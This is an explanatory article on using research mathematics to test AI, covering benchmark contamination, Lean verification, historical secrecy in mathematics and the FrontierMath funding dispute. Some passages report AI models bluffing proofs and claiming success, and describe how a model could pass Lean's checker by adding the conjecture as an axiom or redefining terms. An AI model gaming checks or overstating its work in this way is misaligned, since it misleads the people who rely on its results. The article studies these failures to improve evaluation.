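# Research mathematics as a test of AI, and what happens when the results are kept private

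## Why proofs are used to test AI reasoning

Companies that build artificial intelligence use research mathematics to measure how well their systems reason. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and write answers, computer code or arguments on request. In 2026 two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, used such models to prove statements that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Several of the models were internal, meaning that the company used them but had not released them, so nobody outside could test them.

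Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, while an AI company benefits because it shows what its model can do. They therefore disagree about when a company should show a result and what it should publish with it. The dispute matters even to people who will never read the proofs, because mathematical results have become a large part of the public evidence about the newest models, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the company leaves out.

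### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a precise statement that someone believes to be true and nobody has proved. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody is publicly known to have answered, though a company may have an answer that it has not shown.

The strict definition of a proof goes back about a century, to the mathematician David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom, assumed at the outset, or follows from two earlier statements, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new one. For example, "n is even" follows from "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even." The last statement is the theorem. Working mathematicians write far shorter proofs, leaving out steps that a trained reader can fill in.

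To refute a conjecture, one failing case is enough, and mathematicians call such a case a counterexample. A famous one concerns a guess by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. Euler supposed that for any n greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. On that view four fifth powers of positive whole numbers could never sum to a fifth power. The whole text of Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, is two sentences long, and reports that a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer had found this:

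$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

The reader can check it. A fifth power always ends in the same digit as the number itself, so the left side must end like 7 + 4 + 0 + 3 = 14, that is, in a 4, and so must the right side. That is only a quick test. The full one takes a few minutes with a pencil:

| Number | Fifth power |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14,348,907 |
| 84 | 4,182,119,424 |
| 110 | 16,105,100,000 |
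| 133 | 41,615,795,893 |
| Sum of the four | 61,917,364,224 |
| 144 | 61,917,364,224 |

Finding the equation is harder than checking it. Checking takes twenty multiplications, four for each of the five fifth powers, and then adding four numbers. But there are about 18 million ways to pick four positive whole numbers below 144, even ignoring their order, and the searchers could not know beforehand that a solution existed or that searching up to 144 would be enough to find one.

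If Euler had been right about fifth powers, no search could have shown it, because there are infinitely many whole numbers. Someone would have needed an argument that covers every case, like the one that proves his guess for cubes. The encyclopedia article *Euler's sum of powers conjecture* lists the guess as false for fourth and fifth powers and undecided from sixth powers up. A general argument is also harder to check than a sum. Specialists may need weeks to check a long one, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result that others rely on. Checking a proof is still usually much easier than finding one, and the use of proofs as a test depends on that difference.

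### What mathematics offers a tester, and where it misleads

A reader or a computer can check a proof without the laboratory work needed to test a new drug or alloy. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* says the AI industry became fixated on pure mathematics because a proof's conclusion is true or false whatever the judge's taste, which makes it a better basis for comparing models than the quality of their poetry. Mathematics also has problems at every level, from school exercises to questions open for a century, so testers can always find harder ones when the current ones get too easy.

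The third attraction has to do with memory. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It measures reasoning only if the model has not already seen the answers. A test is contaminated when its questions, their answers or close relatives of them are in the training data. This easily happens by accident, because developers collect text from the whole web, including popular tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a simple way to detect it. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model, the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a common test, and had it continue the text. It reproduced the missing part of more than half the questions. A model that can do this has very probably seen the questions, so its score on that test is weak evidence of reasoning. Even very little exposure may be enough to improve results. In the experiments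 of *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), one copy of the test in the training data made small models perform better than the researchers' formula predicted for unlimited computing on clean data. Commercial models are far larger, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

The usual defence is a held-out set of test questions, which the tester keeps from the developer so that someone else can check the score. Keeping the questions secret is difficult because the tester has to show them to the model, which usually runs on its developer's computers. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried out questions from their own unpublished research on commercial models. They switched off data sharing but still had to accept that Google would keep the exchanges for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

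Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open* that the solution to an open problem cannot leak into training data until somebody finds it. After that, the problem no longer works as a test, at least for models trained later.

A problem is called "open" when nobody is known to have solved it, but the mathematical literature is very large and may already contain an answer. Scientific American describes a proof from the start-up Axiom Math that turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. There is also a wide range of cases between copying and original work. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a solution may apply or recombine known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research, and that a small tweak everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

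Search can also solve a problem without much insight. The CDC 6600 disproved a conjecture of Euler's by searching through fifth powers, and nobody took this as evidence that the machine could reason. A language model with a lot of computing power can write and run its own searches, so a counterexample alone doesn't show how the model found it.

Most work that people would like to hand to an AI, such as drafting a contract or planning a hospital's budget, is harder to check than a proof. Mathematics is easy to train on because it is easy to grade. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues remark that problems with a short, definite answer suit reinforcement learning, a method in which a program rewards the model for each correct result. Mathematical scores can therefore rise faster than ability at tasks that a program can't grade, and a striking theorem is weak evidence about those tasks. Tao (2026),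 in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes a related point about mathematics itself, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Proofs are also only part of mathematical research. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark tests solving problems but not finding them, which in much of research is the harder part.

### Three kinds of test

The easiest test to grade asks for a final answer, such as a number or a formula, which a program compares with the answer key. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult problems written for this kind of test, works this way. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so a model can get full marks with bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports what people found when they read models' solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems. The models got 117 final answers right, or 80%, but only about half of those rested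 on sound reasoning. On the subset from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students, they got 13 answers right, none of them by a valid argument. The models date from early 2025 and the percentages are out of date, but the method still has this weakness because a model can often guess an answer from a pattern or a few small cases. The answer key can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

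In a written-proof test, experts read the whole argument. This catches lucky guesses, but it takes many hours of skilled reading, and the readers can disagree or be fooled. Models' proofs are harder to check than those of human contestants. People generally know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models tested on the 2025 USA olympiad in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) almost always claimed success and often dismissed the decisive step as trivial. Better models still do some of this. Referees recruited for *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly found solutions that were meticulous in the routine parts and vague at the hardest step, or that cited papers for claims those papers do not contain. The next round of that project, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), allowed negative marks for wrong solutions, so a bluff could score lower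 than a blank page, which received zero. A mark also means little without the marking scheme. In an online discussion shortly before the 2025 International Olympiad (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Myers observed that the official schemes are not public, so a company that wanted a score comparable with the students' had to arrange the marking with the organizers.

An open-problem test has no answer key. Some open problems ask for an object that a program can check, as Euler's did. Adamczewski counts these as a small minority, and if the object does not exist, no answer can pass. The makers of one collection of such problems estimate that 10 to 40% of them are unsolvable. The alternative is to require a computer-verifiable proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so that a false conjecture can still be used as a test question.

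Adamczewski did this with 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns. The best model settled 147 of them (30%) with a limit of $50 per attempt. With $200 per attempt, the best model settled 44% of a random sample of 100 of these conjectures. These rates are high for unsolved problems, but it is unclear how many people had tried to solve them, and some may have been open because they had received little attention rather than because they were hard. For 47% of the conjectures, the catalogue's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the whole set.

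The wording of the problem is another weak point. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn, with each later model receiving only those still unsolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, at a median cost of under two dollars a try. Fresh copies of the same models reviewed the proposals and passed 84% of them, but no human specialist checked them, so the share that is correct may be lower. About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two rounds were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would try them first. Some were degenerate cases, such as a graph with a single point, or the trivial group, which has only one element. These refute the conjecture as printed, but whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude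 them. A little editing would repair many such conjectures, and the corrected versions would still be open.

AI systems progressed through these tests so quickly that by July 2026 school contests were no longer a useful measure of the best models. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the news timeline of Lean, a proof-checking language. In the spring of 2025 general-purpose models were still giving confident but faulty proofs on the American olympiad. Later that year, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored at gold-medal level at the International Olympiad. By January 2026 a system from Axiom had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates, and AI had helped settle several mostly obscure questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On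 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a central problem about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had found.

### How Lean checks a proof

As the proofs got longer and more numerous, human readers could not keep up, and companies turned to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. A formalization is a statement and its proof written in such a language. Producing one used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres,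 at about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

First, someone writes the conjecture in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Then a person or a model writes the proof, which may include commands that fill in routine steps automatically. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks this chain and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules and the end result is exactly the original statement. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed first. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

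A model rewarded for passing the kernel's check may find a way to pass without proving the conjecture. It could assume the conjecture as an extra axiom, or redefine a word in the statement so that the claim becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a separate checker, Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement and requires the submission to prove it with the same definitions. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again on an isolated machine. An error in the kernel itself could still let a false proof through. Lean's developers have dealt with one such bug, and there may be others, but people can also export a proof and check it with independent software, which makes an undetected error much less likely.

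Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the language, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Suppose someone writes it in Lean for all natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean checks only that the statement is well formed. This mistake does little harm, since no proof of the false statement could pass. A mistake that makes a hard conjecture easy is more dangerous, because a model can prove the easy version and the kernel will correctly accept the proof, even though the original problem is still open.

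A person who knows both Lean and the field can often rule this out by reading a few lines. For other problems, Mathlib does not yet have the necessary definitions, so the formal statement must include its own. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The Lean code published with a paper may also leave out the paper's main theorem entirely. OpenAI published Lean files for about 290 of its results in October 2026, and according to Xena, around 38 of them do not state the main theorem of the corresponding paper. OpenAI had never claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it.

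Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, stress that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is then true, but the written proof that mathematicians read may still have a gap. This objection has limited force when judging whether a model has solved the problem, since a valid formal proof is a proof wherever it came from. It matters much more if the aim is to learn from the paper.

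### What a company can hold back

Even when a published proof is beyond doubt, outsiders may learn little from it about the model that produced it. How much they can conclude depends on which of four things the company publishes: the result, the record of attempts, the model and the test.

A result is a theorem together with its proof. A company can keep a result secret, or announce that it has a proof without showing it. In the second case, outsiders have only the company's word, and other mathematicians must decide whether to keep working on a problem that may already be solved.

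The record of attempts covers which problems the company tried and how it chose them, how often it tried each one, with what prompts and at what computing cost, and how many attempts failed. Without it, nobody can work out the success rate, which is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. A model that solves ten problems out of twelve and a model that solves ten out of a thousand can produce the same ten papers. When OpenAI presented ten results on 1 August 2026, it gave a cost of under $2,000 for each, but Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Tao had complained about AI mathematics in general that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the amount of human help usually goes unreported. That help matters because a skilled mathematician who steers the model toward the right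 idea may have done the hardest part.

If the company keeps the model internal, outsiders cannot rerun it on the same problem, try it on a similar one or compare it with a competitor's. They can examine only the outputs that the company chooses to share.

A test's questions, answers, or grading program can also be kept private. This secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a held-out test is no longer useful once it is public, but it prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions or repeating the grading. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticizes FrontierMath's collection of open problems because one has to buy access to the grading program to find out whether a solution is correct. A held-out test also does not serve its purpose if the AI's developer can see it, even if the public cannot.

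A company can release some of the four and keep the rest private. OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026, along with a large set of results, Lean files for many of them, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on the number of problems attempted. Readers could check the proofs and roughly estimate the success rate, but they could not give the model a problem of their own because OpenAI kept it internal.

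## Mathematics kept secret before AI

People kept valuable mathematical results secret long before 2026, and historians know what happened in two of these cases. In the sixteenth century a few Italians kept a way of solving cubic equations to themselves because it won them public contests. In the 1970s the British intelligence agency GCHQ concealed a kind of encryption that now protects much of the internet.

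### A formula that won contests

A cubic equation contains the cube of an unknown number, as in x³ + 6x = 20. Mathematicians had wanted a general rule for solving such equations since antiquity, instead of finding answers by trial. In his standard textbook of 1494, Luca Pacioli listed several types of cubic as unsolved and hinted that they might be unsolvable, according to *Sidelights on the Cardan-Tartaglia Controversy* (Nordgaard, 1938).

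Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer at the University of Bologna, found a rule for solving cubic equations of the type x³ + px = q in about 1505 or 1515 (early accounts differ). Mathematicians of the time rejected negative numbers, so they treated what is now one cubic equation as 13 separate types. Del Ferro never printed the rule. He told a few people, including his pupil Antonio Maria Fior, and wrote it in a manuscript that passed to his son-in-law and has since disappeared.

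Mathematicians kept results secret largely for professional reasons. Katscher (2006) explains in *Who Is Tartaglia Really?* that a university teacher's reappointment and pay depended on contests in which two scholars set each other problems. Teachers outside the universities had as much at stake, since a loser's pupils left and a winner was invited to lecture in other cities. By custom, nobody could set a problem he could not solve himself, so someone with a private rule could set any number of fair problems that only he could answer. He would have lost that advantage by publishing the rule.

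Fior used the rule in this way after del Ferro died. In early 1535 he challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a self-taught mathematics teacher in Venice. Each man left thirty sealed problems with a notary for the other to solve within forty or fifty days. All of Fior's problems were the same type of cubic, presented in different ways. In one of them, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. If the profit is x, he paid x³, so x³ + x = 500 and the profit is about 7.9 ducats.

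Tartaglia did not take the contest seriously until he heard that a "great master" had given Fior the solution thirty years before. He then found the rule himself, eight days before the deadline. By his own account, he solved all thirty of Fior's problems in two hours, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Fior's failure is a little odd, because one of Tartaglia's four surviving questions leads to x³ + 4x = 13, which is exactly the type Fior was supposed to know. Either Fior could not use the rule he had inherited or the story was exaggerated.

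Fior's boasting had revealed that a solution existed, which was valuable to know even without the rule. Tartaglia was also unusually well prepared to find it, because he had been working on another type of cubic since at least 1530.

### The rule at work

Tartaglia later put his rule into verse, and MacTutor's *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations* gives a translation. For the equation x³ + 9x = 26 the poem comes to this:

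1. Find two numbers that differ by 26 and whose product is the cube of a third of 9. A third of 9 is 3, and its cube is 27, so the numbers are 27 and 1.
2. Take their cube roots, 3 and 1.
3. Subtract one from the other. The answer is x = 2, and indeed 8 + 18 = 26.

To see why this works, write x as a difference, u − v. Multiplying out the cube gives

$$(u-v)^3 + 3uv(u-v) = u^3 - v^3$$

This is the equation x³ + px = q, as long as 3uv = p and u³ − v³ = q. So the difference of u³ and v³ is q and their product is (p/3)³. Finding two numbers from their difference and product takes only a quadratic equation, which mathematicians already knew how to solve. The general formula is

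$$x = \sqrt[3]{\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{p}{3}\right)^3}+\tfrac{q}{2}} \;-\; \sqrt[3]{\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{p}{3}\right)^3}-\tfrac{q}{2}}$$

For x³ + 6x = 20, the cubic formula gives ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10). The cube roots simplify to √3 + 1 and √3 − 1, so their difference is exactly 2.

### Cardano's oath

Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, wanted to include the rule in an algebra book he was writing. In January 1539 he sent a bookseller to ask Tartaglia for it and offered to print it under Tartaglia's name. Tartaglia answered that he would publish it in a book of his own. He also refused to share his solutions to Fior's problems, because he thought Cardano would work out the rule from a single solved case. He was probably right to worry, since an exact answer like the one with √108 shows most of the formula.

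Cardano tried insults, then flattery, then an invitation to Milan. There, on 25 March 1539, he swore on the Gospels never to publish the rule and to write it down only in cipher, and Tartaglia gave him the poem containing it. The details of the oath come from Tartaglia, who had reason to make it sound solemn. In the same conversation, Tartaglia explained that he was guarding the rule partly because it was a key to many other equations, which he meant to solve himself once he had finished translating Euclid.

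He never did. Cardano and his student Lodovico Ferrari found how to turn cubics with an x² term into cubics without one, and Ferrari went on to solve equations containing the fourth power of x. Cardano published all of it in the *Ars Magna* of 1545, with rules for all 13 types of cubic. In the chapter on del Ferro's type (translated in Smith's *Source Book in Mathematics*), he credits del Ferro with the discovery and Tartaglia with finding the rule independently. He also writes that Tartaglia gave him the rule without a proof, so he had to find one.

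Ferrari later defended the broken promise. He wrote that he and Cardano had visited del Ferro's son-in-law in 1542 and had seen the same rule in del Ferro's own papers. If so, Tartaglia had no exclusive claim to it. Katscher accepts the story, but Nordgaard finds it unconvincing, because the *Ars Magna* credits del Ferro without mentioning any such papers.

Keeping the rule secret won Tartaglia a famous victory, but by his own account he waived the stake, and he died poor. Del Ferro held his post until his death, though none of these historians mentions a contest in which he used the rule. Both men lost credit to Cardano, whose name the formula still bears. Masotti's encyclopedia entry *Ferro (or Ferreo, Dal Ferro, Del Ferro), Scipione* calls the name a mistake, since Cardano was only the first to publish the formula.

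The harm to mathematics was probably greater, because almost nobody could build on the rule for thirty or forty years. After Cardano learned it, he and Ferrari took only six years to solve the remaining cubics and the fourth-power equation, while Tartaglia's last treatise went no further than quadratics.

### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Armed forces therefore had to produce and deliver enormous quantities of keys. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, began to doubt this assumption after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. The report described a phone line on which the listener adds noise to drown out the speaker and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the speaker and listener shared no secret beforehand.

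In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis (1970) proved that something similar could work for digital messages. The recipient makes up a secret key, scrambles it with one machine and sends the result openly. The sender uses that result to encrypt the message with a second machine. Only someone with the original key can decrypt the message, using a third machine. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares this to handing out open padlocks that anybody can snap shut but only the owner can unlock. Ellis's machines were imaginary look-up tables, far too large to build, so he had proved only that such a system was possible in principle. For more than three years, nobody at GCHQ found a practical one.

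Clifford Cocks had been there about six weeks when his mentor described the problem to him. He had just left a doctorate in number theory, and he worked out the answer at home in one evening. He told Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it helped not to know how many people had already failed. The recipe in Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, works like this with very small numbers:

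1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and announces their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 3. She raises 3 to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends only the remainder, which is 12.
3. The recipient works out two decoding exponents. For the first he needs a number that, multiplied by 5, leaves remainder 1 on division by 6 (one less than 7). That number is 5, since 25 = 4 × 6 + 1. For the second he needs a number that, multiplied by 7, leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 (one less than 5). That is 3, since 21 = 5 × 4 + 1.
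4. He computes 12⁵ = 248,832, which leaves remainder 3 on division by 7, and 12³ = 1,728, which leaves remainder 3 on division by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both is 3, the message.

The decoding works because remainders of powers repeat. When successive powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders repeat every six steps. The sender took the 35th power and the recipient took the 5th power of the result, which makes the 175th power. Since 175 = 29 × 6 + 1, the remainder is the same as for the first power, which is 3. The same argument works for division by 5, where the cycle has four steps.

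An eavesdropper knows the method and sees 35 and 12, but needs 5 and 7 to find the decoding exponents. Anyone can factor 35, but Cocks estimated that factoring a large product N would take roughly the fourth root of N steps, or about 10²⁵ for a 100-digit number. The work for the sender and recipient grows only like the square or cube of the number of digits.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, soon found other methods. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson 1974) describes one that sends a message between two people three times, with each adding and then removing his own layer of encryption. Later that year he thought of a simpler method. Two people openly agree on a number x and a divisor q, and each picks a secret exponent, a or b. One sends the remainder when xᵃ is divided by q, and the other sends the remainder for xᵇ. Each raises the number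 he receives to his own secret exponent and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the remainder of xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. Williamson did not write this method up until August 1976.

### The public discoveries

GCHQ soon lost its lead. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in the United States, published the general idea of public-key cryptography, as Ellis's non-secret encryption is now known. That November they published Williamson's second method, restricted to prime q. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA, now named after their initials. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis calls the differences between RSA and Cocks's method superficial. The main difference is that RSA lets the recipient choose the encrypting exponent, whereas Cocks always used N.

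These were independent rediscoveries. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. The evidence that GCHQ was first came from GCHQ itself two decades later, but Diffie accepted that the two groups had invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

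Ellis argued that cryptography differs from other sciences because its results are most valuable when opponents know least about them. The argument is weaker here because GCHQ did not use the invention. It shared the idea with allied agencies, studied how to build it and decided that 1970s hardware made it too expensive, a decision Cocks considered correct. Secrecy kept other governments from learning the method from GCHQ, but that advantage ended when the Americans published.

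Secrecy deprived the mathematicians of public recognition. Cocks found out about RSA from a copy of Scientific American and could tell nobody outside GCHQ that he had found it first. He says that people at GCHQ don't much care whose solution it is. Ellis evidently did care that colleagues credited the right person, since he used part of his history to insist that Williamson's second method, which people kept attributing to Ellis, was Williamson's.

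GCHQ also missed out on other people's ideas. Its engineers had worried about authentication, meaning how to be sure who is at the other end of the line. Ellis learned the solution from Diffie and Hellman's first paper, according to the slides in Cocks's *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008). Two outsiders who started six years later had solved a problem that the agency had not. The slides also list what followed publication, including proofs of security, new attacks, elliptic-curve methods and the standards that protect web traffic. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) recounts that Ellis once told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did". An earlier announcement might not have brought the products forward by much, because they needed cheap computers and then the internet, but the theory needed neither.

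GCHQ disclosed the work in December 1997. Cocks says it did so because he was due to give a talk on public-key cryptography and expected someone to ask whether he had helped invent it. Ellis, who had written his history of the work ten years earlier, died on 25 November, a few weeks before the disclosure.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Secret | Found | Found again by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
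| Rule for x³ + px = q | del Ferro, about 1505 or 1515 | Tartaglia, 1535 | 20 to 30 years |
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| Encryption by multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | under 3½ years |
| Key exchange with powers | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 2 years |

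These four gaps can't establish how long mathematical secrets typically last, because historians can study only the secrets that came out. Nordgaard suspects that the contest system caused many discoveries to be lost permanently. But the gaps show that a holder's silence could not keep a result from others who were working on the same question. GCHQ's lead over Diffie and Hellman was much shorter than del Ferro's over Tartaglia, even though Tartaglia had a hint that a solution existed and Diffie and Hellman did not.

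Later claims that someone had found a secret result first also depended on which records survived. Cocks had a dated report. For del Ferro, historians rely on the testimony of Tartaglia and Cardano and on a manuscript in Bologna, in which a later lecturer there copied out the rule and named del Ferro as its source.

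## FrontierMath and the test OpenAI paid for

Test writers have their own reason for secrecy, because a model can learn the answers to any question on the web. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, launched its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 and kept nearly all of it private. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced a record score on it. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the questions and answers.

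### How Epoch built the benchmark

By late 2024 the best models scored over 90% on older tests such as GSM-8K and MATH, so those tests were of little use for comparing them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes several hundred harder problems that Epoch worked on with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and writers of olympiad questions. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

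Because a program checks only the final answer, the authors had to make their problems "guessproof", meaning there was less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. A model can write and run Python code before submitting its answer. None of the six models Epoch tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems.

The original 300 problems have three tiers of difficulty. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a Chinese news article, compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate or olympiad questions, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of an early doctoral student. In July 2025 Epoch added 50 problems as Tier 4. For these, professors and postdoctoral researchers carried out research projects lasting a few weeks and turned each result into a question with a checkable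 answer. Epoch thought that AI might not solve some of them for decades. It has published only 12 of the 350 problems, as examples.

### A sample problem

One public example uses the curve p(x) = p(y), where p is a polynomial. The line x = y is always part of this curve, and the rest is usually a single piece. The problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 whose curve breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients and only odd powers of x, starting with x¹⁹ and ending with −19x. The answer to submit is p(19).

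Smaller cases show what to look for. If p(x) = x³ − 3x, then

$$p(x)-p(y) = (x-y)(x^2+xy+y^2-3)$$

so the curve is a line and an ellipse. For p(x) = x⁵ − 5x³ + 5x it is a line and two ellipses, which already makes three pieces. Both polynomials belong to a family named after the Russian mathematician Chebyshev. The member of degree n turns t + 1/t into tⁿ + 1/tⁿ, and the member of degree 19 meets all the conditions.

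To find p(19), choose t so that t + 1/t = 19 and write Lₙ for tⁿ + 1/tⁿ. Then L₀ = 2, L₁ = 19, and

$$L_{n+1} = 19L_n - L_{n-1}$$

This gives 359, then 6,802, and so on up to L₁₉ = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179, which is the answer.

Nobody could guess that number, but a model that recognizes the Chebyshev family can compute it and get full marks without proving that the curve splits or that no other polynomial would work. The same thing happened in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved, said the solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

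### What OpenAI had, and what the contributors knew

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the change and relayed a second-hand report that OpenAI also had the problems and solutions.

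Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

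Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The public therefore learned of OpenAI's involvement on the same day that OpenAI announced o3's good score.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems had more reason to feel misled. To prevent leaks, Epoch had them sign secrecy agreements and told them not to email about the problems or use online editors such as Overleaf. Many assumed that no AI company would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied to the LessWrong post that Epoch had told some contributors about funding from an AI lab, but not systematically and without naming the lab. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder's identity and what it could see, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract only partly excuses Epoch's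 silence, because Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, as it later acknowledged.

Some readers of the post didn't see the harm, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems to train on. Others answered that good tests are much scarcer than training problems. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score. Contributors who thought they were helping outsiders watch for dangerous abilities may instead have helped a company build them. It is hard to say how much this mattered in practice, but contributors should have been able to decide for themselves whether to take that risk.

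### Was the test contaminated?

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders couldn't check it and developers often train on test questions without noticing. A company that keeps such a promise can still use the scores to choose between versions of a model, which can inflate the final score.

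Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25% score was legitimate and saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about it. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu had written as though this held-out set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

Once the set existed, Epoch could compare models' results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with results on the others. A model that had learned the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro did the opposite on Tier 4, solving 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it did not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives similar figures for the next record holder:

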